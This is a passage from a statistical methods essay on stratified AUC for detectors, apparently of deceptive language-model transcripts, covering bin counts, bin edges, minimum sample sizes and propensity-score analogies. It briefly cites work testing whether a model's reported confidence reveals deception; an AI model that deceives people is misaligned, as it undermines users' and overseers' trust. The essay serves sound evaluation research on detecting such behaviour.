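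In the same data, half of the hospitals had AUCs between 0.70 and 0.81, and van Klaveren and colleagues estimated that 76% of the variation between hospitals was not due to chance. They therefore preferred a random-effects average, which assumes that the true AUC varies between hospitals. This average was 0.77, with a predicted range of 0.60 to 0.95 for a new hospital. A similar analysis for a detector could show whether its AUC varies across length bins by more than chance.

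### A comparison with randomised experiments

Experimenters face a related choice when they divide subjects into strata after assigning treatment (post-stratification). They take the difference between treated and untreated subjects in each stratum and average these differences. Miratrix, Sekhon and Yu (2012), in *Adjusting Treatment Effect Estimates by Post-Stratification in Randomized Experiments*, showed that this can greatly reduce variance, but many poorly chosen strata can increase it.

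One set of simulations used a covariate unrelated to the outcome, divided into one stratum for every ten subjects. Post-stratification did about 15% worse than a simple difference in means, regardless of the size of the experiment. Another simulation used 200 subjects and a covariate that did predict the outcome. As the number of strata increased from 1 to 20, the variance dropped sharply, levelled off and then climbed, with five strata doing best.

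This differs from the table above, where 100 bins were nearly as precise as one, mainly because experiments often have similar numbers of treated and untreated subjects, so a stratum of ten has few of either. The AUC formula behaves similarly when the classes are equally common. With five positives and five negatives in every bin, the variance of the stratified AUC is 10% higher than with one large bin, and chance departures from an even split increase it further. Small bins lose little precision in the running example only because it has 19 negatives for every positive.

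Stratifying an experiment also reduces noise in the outcome by removing differences between strata. Binning by length does not similarly reduce the standard error of a useless detector's AUC, because an AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and for a useless detector its variance depends only on the class counts.

### Positives that drop out

When a bin has no negatives, its positives are left out of the average. The remaining positives may not be typical, in which case the average describes a different population.

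Suppose a detector works well on short texts and badly on long ones:

| Bin | Positives | Negatives | Within-bin AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20 | 900 | 0.80 |
| Medium | 40 | 95 | 0.70 |
| Long | 40 | 5 | 0.55 |

The stratified AUC is 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.66. If we split the long bin in two, all five negatives might fall in the shorter half with 15 of the positives, leaving the other 25 positives with no negatives to be compared with. If the AUC in the shorter half is still 0.55, the stratified AUC over the remaining 75 positives is (20 × 0.80 + 40 × 0.70 + 15 × 0.55)/75 = 0.70. The same detector gets a higher AUC because the calculation now excludes a quarter of the positives, all from the group it handles worst. If narrower bins removed all 40 long positives, the stratified AUC would be 0.73.

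The number of positives lost depends heavily on the number of negatives available. In the running example, bins a tenth of a standard deviation wide would lose only two or three of the 100 positives on average, nearly all of them very long. If there were 100 negatives instead of 1,900, the same bins would lose about 24.

More data can fix the problem if negatives with those baseline scores exist but the sample missed them. In a randomised experiment, a stratum lacks treated or untreated subjects only by chance, and Miratrix and colleagues show that this becomes very unlikely as strata grow. The same isn't guaranteed for detector data. If every transcript above some length is deceptive, more sampling won't produce an honest one that long. The baseline alone identifies these transcripts as deceptive, and there is no within-bin AUC to estimate. Merging the bin with its neighbour would give an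 AUC, but only by comparing the long positives with shorter negatives, which brings back residual confounding.

It therefore helps to report what share of the positives the average covers and how the excluded ones differ. Medical studies that match patients sometimes do this. *Prophylactic epidural blood patch for cerebrospinal fluid leakage* reports that 8 of 86 treated patients and 54 of 132 controls had no match, and says that its main comparison describes a selected population, not all the controls it enrolled. A detector evaluation could likewise state that its AUC describes, for example, 75 of 100 positives and none of the longest texts.

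### Minimum counts

Researchers often set a minimum number of cases below which they won't report an AUC. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* uses the weakest possible rule, checking only that both classes occur in each of its five length groups. Ten per class is a common choice. The documentation for the eval_toolkit software package, *Stratified PR-AUC & the gap-flag report*, describes a function that calculates a precision-recall score on the middle half of text lengths and raises an error if either class has fewer than ten cases there. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) apply the same minimum in *Confidently Deceptive* when testing whether a language model's reported confidence in its answers reveals deception.

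A minimum of ten per class prevents the worst results, but it does not make an AUC precise. With ten of each, a useless detector's AUC has a standard error of 0.13 and a 95% range of 0.24 to 0.76. With ten positives and plentiful negatives, the range is still 0.32 to 0.68. Asad and colleagues report an AUC of 0.677 based on 24 deceptive and 160 other responses, with a 95% interval from 0.564 to 0.788. Both counts are well above the minimum, yet the data are compatible with anything from a weak signal to a fairly good one.

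Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, had even fewer cases. They tested four hallucination detectors on two small language models, asking each model 200 trivia questions. Correct answers were the rarer class, with 12 from one model and 5 from the other. The detectors' 95% intervals were between 0.13 and 0.36 wide. For semantic entropy on the model with 12 correct answers, the interval ran from 0.499 to 0.859.

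The narrowest interval came from the model with only five correct answers, and it may understate the uncertainty. Mittal and Mittal obtained their intervals by bootstrapping, or repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed cases. If the five correct answers happen to have similar scores, so will the correct answers in every new sample, and the interval will be narrow even if other correct answers would have varied more. High AUCs also have smaller standard errors. Mittal and Mittal conclude that the ranking of detectors reverses between the two models, but on the second model all four AUCs lie between 0.856 and 0.892, so their order there could easily be due to chance.

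Raising the minimum removes more of the data. In 2014, van Klaveren and colleagues included only European hospitals with more than five deaths, which left 35 hospitals and 2,081 patients. In 2019, they used the same trial but required more than ten deaths, leaving 19 hospitals and 1,716 patients. The stricter rule removed nearly half the hospitals but less than a fifth of the patients.

Such a rule is useful for deciding which single-bin AUCs to print, but applying it to the stratified AUC can be counterproductive. In the running example, a minimum of ten per class would exclude the two shortest bins, with about 3 and 7 positives. The standard error of the average would rise from 0.030 to 0.032, because the rule discards a tenth of the positives, whose small bins were not a problem for the average. The minimum would also give the top bin more weight, raising the length-only detector's expected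 AUC from 0.555 to 0.559. Restricting the test to the middle half of lengths, as eval_toolkit does by default, would keep only about 34 of the 100 positives.

Requiring a minimum number of negatives per bin is more likely to improve precision. Dropping the bin with 40 positives and 5 negatives would reduce the standard error from 0.060 to 0.037. But it would also discard 40% of the positives, all at high baseline risk, so the more precise estimate would cover only the other 60%.

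## How many bins should be used?

Five bins, the usual choice, are too few in the running example. With 1,900 negatives to compare with 100 positives, 50 or even 100 bins remove most of the bias that five bins leave and reduce precision very little. The best number is lower when negatives are scarce.

### The rule of five

Rosenbaum and Rubin (1984), in *Reducing Bias in Observational Studies Using Subclassification on the Propensity Score*, extended Cochran's rule from single covariates to the propensity score. Some software later adopted five strata as the default, including SAS, as its manual *The PSMATCH Procedure* shows. Akers suspects that researchers keep to five out of convenience and to make their results comparable with earlier studies.

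Myers and Louis (2007), in *Optimal Propensity Score Stratification*, object that the choice of quintiles is not based on any measure of performance, observed or theoretical. This is a little unfair to Cochran, who did calculate how much bias remains. But bias alone can't justify choosing five bins, because six remove more. Any argument for a particular number also has to consider the drawbacks of adding bins.

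### Bias and precision in the running example

Mean squared error combines bias and precision by adding the square of the bias to the square of the standard error. Its square root is the typical size of the total error. The table gives these figures for the length-only detector, whose bias is its expected stratified AUC minus 0.50. Every bin holds the same number of negatives. The last two columns give the results with 100 negatives instead of 1,900, still with 100 positives.

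| Number of bins | Bias | Standard error, 1,900 negatives | Total error, 1,900 negatives | Standard error, 100 negatives | Total error, 100 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.214 | 0.030 | 0.216 | 0.041 | 0.218 |
| 2 | 0.123 | 0.030 | 0.127 | 0.046 | 0.131 |
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.050 | 0.075 |
| 10 | 0.030 | 0.031 | 0.043 | 0.054 | 0.062 |
| 20 | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.035 | 0.058 | 0.060 |
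| 50 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.078 | 0.078 |

With 1,900 negatives, going from five bins to 50 halves the total error, and adding more bins hardly changes it. With 100 negatives, the error is lowest at around 10 to 20 bins. If 50 bins were used, each would have only two negatives, and the 15 or so positives in the top bin would all depend on the same two negatives.

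A shortage of positives, by contrast, raises the standard error by about the same proportion whatever the number of bins. The number of bins therefore matters less, but the best number changes little. With 20 positives and 1,900 negatives, 50 bins still give about the lowest total error.

Mean squared error treats bias and noise as equally harmful, but bias is worse when testing whether a detector has any information beyond length, because a confidence interval accounts for noise but not bias. With five bins, the 95% interval for the length-only detector would lie entirely above 0.50 about 44% of the time, rather than the correct 2.5%. This rate falls to 16% with ten bins, 8% with 20, 4% with 50 and 3% with 100.

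Larger datasets make this problem worse. With 10,000 positives and 190,000 negatives, the standard error would be about 0.003. The bias would be five times the standard error with 20 bins and still somewhat larger than it with 100.

### How the number should grow with the data

In *Robust Estimation of Propensity Score Weights via Subclassification*, Linbo Wang and Xiao-Hua Zhou worked out how fast the number of bins, K, should rise with the number of cases, N, when estimating the average effect of a treatment. The estimate converges to the true value as long as K grows without limit, however slowly.

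Getting the error to shrink at the usual statistical rate of 1/√N takes more bins. The proof assumes that the number of bins, K, grows faster than √N. It bounds the bias by the width of the widest bin, which is proportional to 1/K when the bins are quantiles of a score with a limited range, so the bound shrinks faster than the sampling error. A hundred times as much data would therefore call for more than ten times as many bins.

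The second condition is that K·log K/N must go to zero, which keeps K from growing too fast. A treatment effect can be estimated in a bin only if the bin contains both treated and untreated cases. Suppose every case has a probability of at least e of being in each group. A bin of N/K cases then lacks one of the groups with probability at most about 2(1 − e)^(N/K). The probability that at least one of the K bins lacks a group is at most K times that, and it goes to zero if N/K grows faster than log K.

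K could grow like N^0.6 or N^0.9 and satisfy both of these conditions. They also don't determine how many bins to use for 2,000 transcripts, because multiplying K by any constant leaves both satisfied. For actual data, Wang and Zhou propose using the largest K for which every quantile bin still contains both groups. They call this full subclassification.

The theorems concern differences in means, not AUCs, and they assume a correct propensity score model and treatment probabilities that stay away from 0 and 1. The running example breaks the last assumption, since the longest transcripts are almost certain to be positive, but the first condition on K is still roughly right in the example. Doubling the number of bins cuts the bias by slightly less than half, mainly because the top bin has no upper edge, so K would have to grow slightly faster than √N. If length had a limited range, a noisy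 detector's bias would fall to about a quarter with each doubling, and K could grow more slowly.

The largest-K rule does not carry over so well. In the running example, cutting the transcripts into ten bins leaves at least one bin without a positive in about 44% of samples, usually the bin of shortest texts, so the rule would usually stop at around ten bins. But a bin without positives has no weight in the stratified AUC and does no harm. If we require only that each bin has a negative, and cut at the negatives' quantiles, the rule gives 1,900 bins with one negative each, and the standard error is 0.051. The lowest total error lies between these two bin counts.

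### Letting the data choose

Myers and Louis choose the bins that minimise the mean squared error of the estimated treatment effect. They consider two schemes in which only the number of bins has to be chosen: bins with equal numbers of cases and bins that give equally precise estimates. They also consider searching over both the number of bins and their edges.

For a detector, the class counts in each bin are enough to approximate the variance in this calculation. The bias is harder to approximate because it depends on the true AUC at equal baseline, which the test is meant to estimate. One could treat the result from very narrow bins as the truth and measure how much the results from wider bins differ from it, but that difference is noisy, and calculating it requires the detector's scores.

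An artificial detector, whose score is each transcript's length plus random noise unrelated to the label, avoids both problems. The analyst calculates its stratified AUC for each candidate number of bins, K, repeats this many times with fresh noise, and averages the results for each K. Because the detector has no information beyond length, any average above 0.50 reflects differences in length that remain within the bins. Squaring this excess and adding the variance of the AUC gives an estimated mean squared error for each K.

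The number of bins needed depends on how much noise is added to length, because a score that follows length more closely has more bias. The worst case is length with no noise, provided that the risk rises steadily with length. In the running example, length itself has a stratified AUC of 0.604 with five bins, 0.567 with ten, 0.542 with 20, 0.522 with 50 and 0.513 with 100. Even with 100 bins, therefore, a stratified AUC of 0.51 does not rule out that a score is nearly a copy of length.

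Another approach is to keep dividing the data until the two groups are balanced. *A comparison of approaches for stratifying on the propensity score* (Linden, 2017) tests two algorithms that do this, PSCORE and PSTRATA, which partition the cases differently. In simulations, both reduced bias more than five quantile bins did, and PSTRATA was slightly better than PSCORE.

A simple version shows how such a procedure works on the 2,000 transcripts. Start with five bins and use a t-test in each to compare the mean log lengths of positives and negatives. Wherever t exceeds 1.96, split the bin at its negatives' median and test again. With the expected counts and means:

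| Bin tested | Difference in mean log length | t | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 20% of negatives | 0.30 | 3.4 | Split |
| Longest 10% | 0.23 | 2.5 | Split |
| Longest 5% | 0.19 | 1.8 | Stop |

All the other bins pass, so the procedure ends with seven bins. These seven leave a bias of 0.022, less than the 0.030 left by ten equal bins, because the procedure splits where the imbalance is largest.

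This approach is weak because it depends on a significance test. With a tenth of the data, the top bin would hold about six positives and 38 negatives. The same difference of 0.30 would give a t of only 1.1, so the procedure would stop at five bins and leave the whole bias of 0.055. A t below 1.96 in a small bin may only mean that the bin has too few positives to detect the imbalance.

### Simulations with different numbers of strata

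Akers simulated between 100 and 50,000 treated cases with an equal number of controls, 1,000 times at each size, and divided them into 3 to 20 strata. Five strata removed about 83% of the difference in propensity score between the groups, close to the 82% of the difference in length that five bins remove in the running example. Removing 90% required nine strata, and 20 strata removed about 96%. With 10,000 treated cases, each doubling of the number of strata roughly halved the remaining difference, from 0.227 standard deviations with five strata to 0.112 with ten and 0.056 with 20.

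The percentages were almost the same at every sample size, but small samples were often too small for many strata. With 100 treated cases and 100 controls, calculating the remaining difference failed in 2% of runs with five strata, 52% with ten and 95% with 15.

Another simulation seems to favour five strata. Adelson, McCoach and colleagues (2017), in *Developing and Applying the Propensity Score to Make Causal Inferences*, generated 1,000 datasets of 10,000 people in which the treatment had no effect. Before adjustment, the treatment appeared to have an effect of 0.89 standard deviations. They tried 15 propensity models, one for each combination of four covariates, with 5, 10 and 20 strata of equal size. Eight of the models greatly reduced the bias, and in six of those, five strata gave the estimate closest to zero.

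It would be odd if wider strata really adjusted better, and the correlations in the design suggest another explanation. People entered the treatment group if they were in the top half of an assignment variable that correlated at 0.50 with the outcome. One covariate correlated at 0.70 with both. Holding it constant reduces the covariance between assignment and outcome from 0.50 to 0.50 − (0.70 × 0.70) = 0.01. Also holding constant a second covariate, which correlates at 0.70 with assignment, 0.20 with the outcome and 0.20 with the first covariate, brings the covariance to −0.025.

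The same calculation for all eight models gives a negative remainder in the six where five strata did best and a positive one in the two where 20 did best. In those six models, perfect adjustment would therefore push the estimate below zero, which Adelson and colleagues rightly count as bias. Wide strata leave some upward bias that narrow strata would remove, and this upward bias cancels part of the error. The apparent advantage of five strata probably comes from these two errors offsetting each other.

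Adelson and colleagues suggest that some models did better with five strata because dropping people without counterparts in the other group left less data. But about 8,000 people remained even in those models, or about 400 per stratum with 20 strata, so sparse data seems a less likely explanation.

The simulations closest to a test for rare deception come from research on rare drug exposures. Desai and colleagues wanted to know whether taking statins early in pregnancy is associated with birth defects, but only 0.04% of the pregnancies in their data were exposed. They simulated 1,000 cohorts of 20,000 people, with exposure rates from 0.5% to 10%, and compared matching with stratification into 10, 50 and 100 strata. At the lowest rate, a cohort has about 100 exposed people, as many as there are positives in the running example. When fewer than 5% of people were exposed, fine strata based on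 the exposed group's propensity scores gave the best results. When exposure was more common, all the approaches performed equally well. This fits the table above, where narrow bins do little harm as long as the larger class is plentiful.

In Wang and Zhou's simulations, the bias from using five strata levelled off as the sample grew. When the propensity model was correct, full subclassification had the lowest root mean squared error of the four methods compared, and the others came close only in very small samples.

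Their example with real data shows that the choice does not always matter much. Among 2,330 American children, those who took part in school meal programmes had a body mass index 0.53 higher on average than those who did not. The difference became −0.12 (95% interval −0.60 to 0.37) after adjustment with five strata and −0.20 (−0.76 to 0.36) with full subclassification, so neither method showed a clear effect. The finer strata had slightly worse overall balance on the covariates, 0.12 against 0.08 on a standardised measure.

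### Choosing the number before seeing the scores

A researcher who tries several numbers of bins and reports only the most favourable result can make a useless detector look good. The length-only detector will usually look best with the fewest bins, because they leave the most bias. Someone hoping to show that a rival's detector only measures length could instead pick whichever number gave the lowest AUC.

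Wang and Zhou follow Donald Rubin's principle that researchers should finish designing an observational study before they see any outcomes, so they choose K from the covariates and the treatment groups alone. In a detector test, the true label takes the place of the treatment and the detector's score takes the place of the outcome. Researchers can therefore use lengths and labels freely when choosing the bins, as long as they don't use the scores. They can also use the same bins for every detector tested on the same transcripts, so differences between detectors can't come from differences in binning.

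*Predictive State Propensity Subclassification (PSPS)* (Goerg, 2020) fits the propensity model and the outcome model jointly, so the outcomes help determine the strata. This may estimate treatment effects more accurately, and Goerg reports good results in large simulations. In a detector test, however, the scores being tested would help determine the bins, which would make the result harder to trust. If the scores influence the design at all, it is safer to use scores from transcripts set aside for that purpose and left out of the final test. The software package *stratamatch* (2021) offers a "pilot design" for building strata from a prognostic score, which predicts the outcome.

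The weights also need to be fixed in advance, because a researcher who can choose both the number of bins and the weights afterwards has many results to pick from. *Optimally combining propensity score subclasses* (Rudolph, Colson and colleagues, 2016) varied the number of strata and compared weighting them by size with weighting them by precision. Precision weights did slightly better when the treatment effect was the same in every stratum and the groups overlapped well, but size weights did better when the effect varied. In an application to disadvantaged neighbourhoods and mental health among American adolescents, switching to precision weights changed the conclusion.

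If a rule chooses K from the lengths and labels, the confidence interval should account for that choice. Wang and Zhou recommend bootstrapping because the uncertain number of strata makes an explicit variance formula difficult. For a detector, that means choosing K again in each resampled dataset, which isn't necessary when K is fixed.

### Reporting a range

Even when the number of bins is chosen in advance, showing the results for other numbers is useful. *Propensity Score Methods in Health Technology Assessment* recommends repeating the analysis with different numbers of quantiles, and Adelson and colleagues cite the same advice from Imai and van Dyk.

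Changes in AUC as the bins narrow need careful interpretation. The table compares the length-only detector with one that depends on length in the same way but also captures some real information about deception, enough for an AUC of 0.60 at equal length.

| Number of bins | Length-only detector | Detector with real information |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.555 | 0.641 |
| 10 | 0.530 | 0.622 |
| 20 | 0.516 | 0.612 |
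| 50 | 0.507 | 0.605 |
| At exactly equal length | 0.500 | 0.600 |

Both AUCs fall by similar amounts as the number of bins rises. A falling AUC therefore shows that the detector depends at least partly on length, but not whether it depends on anything else. That has to be judged from the level the AUC approaches as bins are added.

We can estimate that level because doubling the number of bins roughly halves the bias. If the bias with 10 bins is twice the bias with 20, then doubling the 20-bin AUC and subtracting the 10-bin AUC cancels the bias. This gives 2 × 0.516 − 0.530 = 0.502 for the length-only detector and 2 × 0.612 − 0.622 = 0.602 for the other detector. This correction should lose little precision, since the two AUCs come from the same transcripts and share most of their noise. But the bias won't halve this way for every baseline, so the estimate works better as a check on the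 main result than as a replacement for it.

Another way to avoid depending on a single number of bins is to average over several. Averaging smooths out the noise from where the edges happen to fall, but it doesn't remove residual confounding, because the bias has the same sign at every number of bins. For the length-only detector, the average over 5, 10 and 20 bins is 0.534, worse than the 0.516 from 20 bins alone. The average should therefore leave out the coarsest bins.

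A useful report gives the following at each number of bins:

- the stratified AUC and its confidence interval
- the stratified AUC of the baseline itself, which shows how much a score based only on the baseline could achieve
- the share of positives that have at least one negative in their bin

### A procedure for one average figure

When the aim is a single stratified AUC, the number of bins can come from these steps, all but the last without the detector's scores:

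1. For 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 bins, calculate the standard error of a useless detector from the class counts, and the share of positives that would have no negatives to compare with.
2. Create an artificial detector from the baseline plus noise, with a correlation at least as high as seems plausible for the real one, and find its average excess over 0.50 at each number of bins.
3. Choose the smallest number for which this excess is no more than about a quarter of the standard error. If precision or coverage deteriorates badly before then, stop earlier and state how much bias may remain.
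4. Write down the number, run the detector, and report the result along with those for about half and twice as many bins.

A bias of a quarter of the standard error raises the chance of wrongly passing a useless detector from 2.5% to a little over 4%. In the running example, the rule gives 50 bins. With 100 negatives, 20 bins nearly satisfy the rule, with a bias of 0.016 and a standard error of 0.058. A stricter limit would be reasonable if the result will support a claim that a detector works, and a looser one if the test is only a first screen.

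### A procedure for reading each bin

To tell whether a detector fails on long texts, we have to look at each bin's AUC separately, so each bin needs enough positives. If negatives are plentiful, a 95% interval of ±0.10 requires about 32 positives, and ±0.15 requires about 14. With 100 positives, we can therefore report about three AUCs with reasonable precision, or seven rough ones.

Three bins would leave a lot of residual confounding. We can instead keep the 50 narrow bins for comparison and combine neighbouring ones into three groups for reporting, with about 33 positives each. Calculating a stratified AUC within each group compares positives only with negatives of similar length, while each reported AUC is still based on enough positives.

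In the running example, the four bins with the longest texts contain about 34 positives and 152 negatives. If we merged these bins into one, the length-only detector would have an AUC of about 0.57. Its average AUC across the four separate bins is 0.52, with a standard error of 0.057.

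## Where should the edges between bins be placed?

For a fixed number of bins, the edges determine which texts share a bin and how much of the baseline's signal remains. The running example has so far used quantile bins with equal numbers of negatives, so with five bins, the top one contains 56 of the 100 positives. Basing the edges on the positives' lengths instead removes much more of the confounding and loses almost no precision when negatives are plentiful.

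### Six ways to cut five bins

If the bin edges are quantiles of the negatives' lengths, adding bins only slowly narrows the length gap between positives and negatives in the top bin. With five, ten and 20 bins, the positives in that bin are 0.30, 0.23 and 0.19 standard deviations longer than the negatives. With 20 bins, the top bin holds 5% of the negatives but still 26 of the positives. Adding bins raises the top bin's lower edge, which removes the shorter texts but leaves the whole upper tail in one bin.

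All rows of the table except the last use five bins and differ only in where the edges are. The difference in length is the average over bins, weighted by positives and measured in standard deviations. The AUC is the expected stratified AUC of the length-only detector, which should be 0.50.

| Edges | Positives in top bin | Difference in length | AUC | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quintiles of the negatives | 56 | 0.18 | 0.555 | 0.030 |
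| Quintiles of all cases | 54 | 0.17 | 0.552 | 0.030 |
| Equal widths from −3.5 to 3.5 | 14 | 0.14 | 0.549 | 0.031 |
| Quintiles of the positives | 20 | 0.11 | 0.534 | 0.031 |
| k-means on the positives | 11 | 0.08 | 0.529 | 0.031 |
| Quintiles of the positives, bottom bin split | 20 | 0.07 | 0.524 | 0.031 |

Bin edges are usually placed at quantiles of all cases, but this works barely better than placing them at quantiles of the negatives, because 19 of every 20 cases are negative.

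Placing the edges at the positives' quintiles (0.16, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.84) puts 20 positives in each bin and, from shortest to longest, about 1,070, 398, 233, 137 and 62 negatives. Within these bins, positives are longer than negatives by an average of 0.30, 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.17. The negatives' quintiles give the same differences in reverse order, because the two normal distributions are mirror images of each other. The 0.30 difference is now in a bin with a fifth of the weight instead of 56%. The chance that this useless detector's 95% interval lies entirely above 0.50 falls from 44% to about 20%.

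The bottom bin is easy to improve because it has many negatives. The last row of the table shows the result of splitting it at the positives' tenth percentile. Another option is to discard very short texts. *Fine stratification*, a method from drug research that uses many narrow strata, excludes only people whose scores fall outside the range that both groups share, according to *Comparison of two propensity score-based methods for balancing covariates*. In the running example, discarding everything below −1.5 loses less than one positive on average and cuts the bottom bin's difference from 0.30 to 0.18.

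Equal-width bins do fairly well in the table, but their edges depend on the most extreme texts. If one transcript had a log length of 7, five equal-width bins would span −3.5 to 7, and two of them would hold 96% of the positives.

The k-means algorithm chooses the edges that minimise the average squared distance between each case and the mean of its bin. Applying it to the positives' lengths comes close to minimising the weighted difference in length, which is roughly proportional to the variance within each bin when the bins are narrow. The edges are at −0.24, 0.62, 1.38 and 2.24, so the middle bins are wider than quantile bins and the outer edges are further into the tails.

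Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) also arrived at k-means in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, but their aim was to estimate an image classifier's accuracy from as few labelled images as possible. They showed that when labels are allocated in proportion to stratum size, the estimate is most precise if the strata minimise the k-means objective on the classifier's predicted accuracy for each image. On one dataset this cut the number of labels needed about tenfold. Their result concerns the precision of an average, not confounding, so it doesn't by itself support k-means for a detector test.

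When the edges come from the positives' quantiles, each edge should be halfway between two neighbouring positives rather than on one of them. If there were 100 bins, each starting exactly at a positive's length, every positive would be the shortest text in its bin, and length would have an AUC of 0 within bins.

### Fine stratification for rare exposures

Studies of rarely used drugs have the same problem as studies with few positives. If 100 of 20,000 people took a drug, strata with equal numbers of people may put most of those 100 into one or two strata. Desai and Franklin (2019), in *Alternative approaches for confounding adjustment in observational studies using weighting*, list three ways to set the edges: by the propensity scores of the whole cohort, by those of the smaller group, or at fixed widths such as 0 to 0.02 and 0.02 to 0.04. For rare exposures they favour the smaller group's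 scores, because every exposed person then belongs to a stratum and little information is lost. Strata without people from both groups drop out.

*A propensity-score-based fine stratification approach for confounding adjustment when exposure is infrequent* (Desai, Rothman and colleagues, 2017) compared the first two options directly in the simulations of statin-like rare exposures described earlier. The study set the edges of 10, 50 and 100 strata from the whole cohort's scores and again from the exposed group's scores, then weighted the unexposed people to match the distribution of exposed people across strata, much as the stratified AUC weights bins by their positives. With 10 and 50 strata, the exposed group's edges gave less bias. When 0.5% or 1% of people were exposed, those edges also gave more precise estimates than matching or another weighting method. In the real data on statins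 in pregnancy, the whole cohort's edges left larger differences in covariates than the exposed group's edges.

The running example shows a similar advantage for the smaller group's edges. The table gives the length-only detector's bias.

| Number of bins | Quantiles of the negatives | Quantiles of the positives |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.034 |
| 10 | 0.030 | 0.014 |
| 20 | 0.016 | 0.006 |

The standard error is about 0.03 throughout. Placing the bin edges at the positives' quantiles therefore brings the bias below a quarter of the standard error with 20 bins, compared with 50 bins when the edges are at the negatives' quantiles.

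SAS's *Propensity Score Stratification* explains that its procedure puts about the same number of treated people in each stratum by default, because strata of equal total size can contain too few treated people for a reliable estimate. Putting similar numbers of positives in each bin also helps when reading the bins of a detector test one by one. The shortest bin had three positives and a standard error of 0.168 with the negatives' quintiles, whereas no bin's standard error exceeds 0.075 with the positives' quintiles.

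Placing bin edges at the positives' quantiles works less well when negatives are scarce. With 100 negatives instead of 1,900, the bin containing the top fifth of the positives would have only about three negatives.

### Edges that equalise variance

Equal-variance edges are placed so that a useless detector's AUC has about the same variance in every bin. This variance is roughly proportional to 1/n1 + 1/n0, where n1 and n0 are the bin's counts of positives and negatives, so the edges account for both classes. Because the formula uses only these counts, the edges can be set before seeing any detector scores.

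In the running example, the resulting edges are close to the positives' quintiles, with about 18 positives in the shortest bin and 23 in the longest. With 100 negatives, the lower edge of the top bin moves down from 1.84 to about 1.26, so the bin holds about 40 positives and 10 negatives. Its AUC is much more precise, but the bin is wider, and its positives are 0.23 standard deviations longer than its negatives, compared with 0.17 before.

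*Propensity score modeling strategies for the causal analysis of observational data* (Hupper Hullsiek and Louis, 2002) compared strata of equal size with strata that balanced the inverse variance of the treatment effect. The balanced strata had lower mean squared error and left more strata usable. Rosenbaum and Rubin's data on heart patients show why equal sizes can be inefficient. In their equal-sized bins, a useless detector's AUC would have a standard error of 0.059 in the bin with 26 surgical patients and 0.033 in the bin with 164.

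For estimating a single stratified AUC, edges that minimise mean squared error, as Myers and Louis tried to do, are better than edges that equalise variances across bins, because equalising variances ignores residual confounding. Equal-variance edges are more useful for reporting each bin's AUC with similar precision.

### Sorting each class separately

The positives and negatives should share the same bin edges. If an analyst divides each class into length quintiles separately, the third quintile of the positives covers different lengths from the third quintile of the negatives, so comparing the two is misleading.

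Take five texts of each class, so that each quintile contains one text:

| Quintile | Length of positive | Length of negative |
|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | 100 |
| Second | 300 | 200 |
| Third | 400 | 300 |
| Fourth | 500 | 400 |
| Fifth | 600 | 500 |

Over all 25 pairs, length has an AUC of 0.68. Within these "quintiles" the positive is always longer, so length has a stratified AUC of 1. If we instead compare only texts of the same length, four of the positives have a matching negative. Each comparison is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5.

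In the running example, sorting each class separately leaves the positives one standard deviation longer in every bin, the same difference as before binning. It also reduces the variation in length within each class in a bin, which makes the difference easier to detect. The AUC of length itself therefore rises from 0.76 to about 0.97, and that of the length-only detector, whose score is partly noise, rises from 0.71 to about 0.81. Converting each text's length to a percentile or standardised score within its own class and binning on the result has the same effect.

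Placing the edges at the positives' quantiles avoids this mistake, because the same edges are then used for both classes. Printing the cut-points and the shortest and longest text of each class in every bin makes the mistake easy to spot. *Methods*, guidance on reporting observational studies, recommends reporting the cut-points and the number of cases and controls in each category.

### Ties, length limits and two peaks

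Many baselines take only a few values. If the baseline is the number of turns and 1,300 of 2,000 transcripts have one turn, the 20th, 40th and 60th percentiles are all 1, and five quantile bins are impossible. Some software stops with an error. An analyst can force equal bin sizes by ranking the transcripts first, but the ranking has to break ties, often by file order. If the file lists all the positives first, the tied positives go into the lowest bins and many of the tied negatives go into other bins.

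Cases with the same baseline score belong in the same bin, even if that bin is much larger than the others. A bin of tied cases has no residual confounding from the baseline, because its positives and negatives all have the same score. The large bin is a problem only if the ties come from coarse measurement, such as lengths rounded to the nearest thousand tokens.

A limit on output length also gives many texts the same length. Suppose the transcripts in the running example stop at 1.5 standard deviations above the negatives' mean. About 31 positives and 127 negatives then have the same recorded length. They should get their own bin, which removes the long upper tail that caused most of the bias. If we merged them with slightly shorter texts, the positives in the bin would again be longer on average than the negatives, because a larger share of them reached the limit. A text cut off by the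 limit may also lack an ending, and a detector could respond to that.

Texts cut off at the length limit have the same recorded length, but they might have had different lengths without the limit. A detector might respond to features of a text that was going to be very long, such as a detailed plan at the start. No choice of bin edges can adjust for this, so one would have to generate the texts again with a higher limit.

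Some baselines have two peaks, for example when a dataset mixes one-line replies with long reports. A quantile bin can then span the gap between them. Suppose such a bin contains 4 positives and 36 negatives from the short peak, and 20 positives and 20 negatives from the long one. Knowing only which peak a text came from gives an AUC of 0.74 in this bin. Placing an edge in the gap lowers this to 0.5 in each of the two resulting bins.

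Desai and Franklin describe two peaks in a comparison of the blood thinners dabigatran and warfarin among 79,265 patients, one of them formed by warfarin patients who had a low probability of receiving dabigatran. Weighting toward the dabigatran patients substantially reduced that peak's influence. They consider this appropriate if doctors would always prefer warfarin for the patients in that peak, but not if the conclusion has to apply to everyone starting either drug. The stratified AUC similarly gives little weight to a large cluster of negatives if few positives are near it. That is reasonable for testing whether a detector depends on length, but the result won't describe how the detector performs on that cluster.

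### When the scale matters

Taking logarithms doesn't change how texts rank by length, so quantile bins contain the same texts whether we measure length in tokens or log tokens. The scale does matter for equal-width bins and for calipers, which limit the difference in baseline score between a matched positive and negative.

Suppose the typical negative in the running example has 500 tokens, each standard deviation in log length doubles the token count, and the longest text has about 5,700 tokens. Five bins of equal width in tokens would each cover about 1,130 tokens. The first bin would hold 88% of the negatives and 57% of the positives, and its positives would still be 0.54 standard deviations longer than its negatives in log length. Bins of equal width in log length would not crowd so many texts into the bottom bin.

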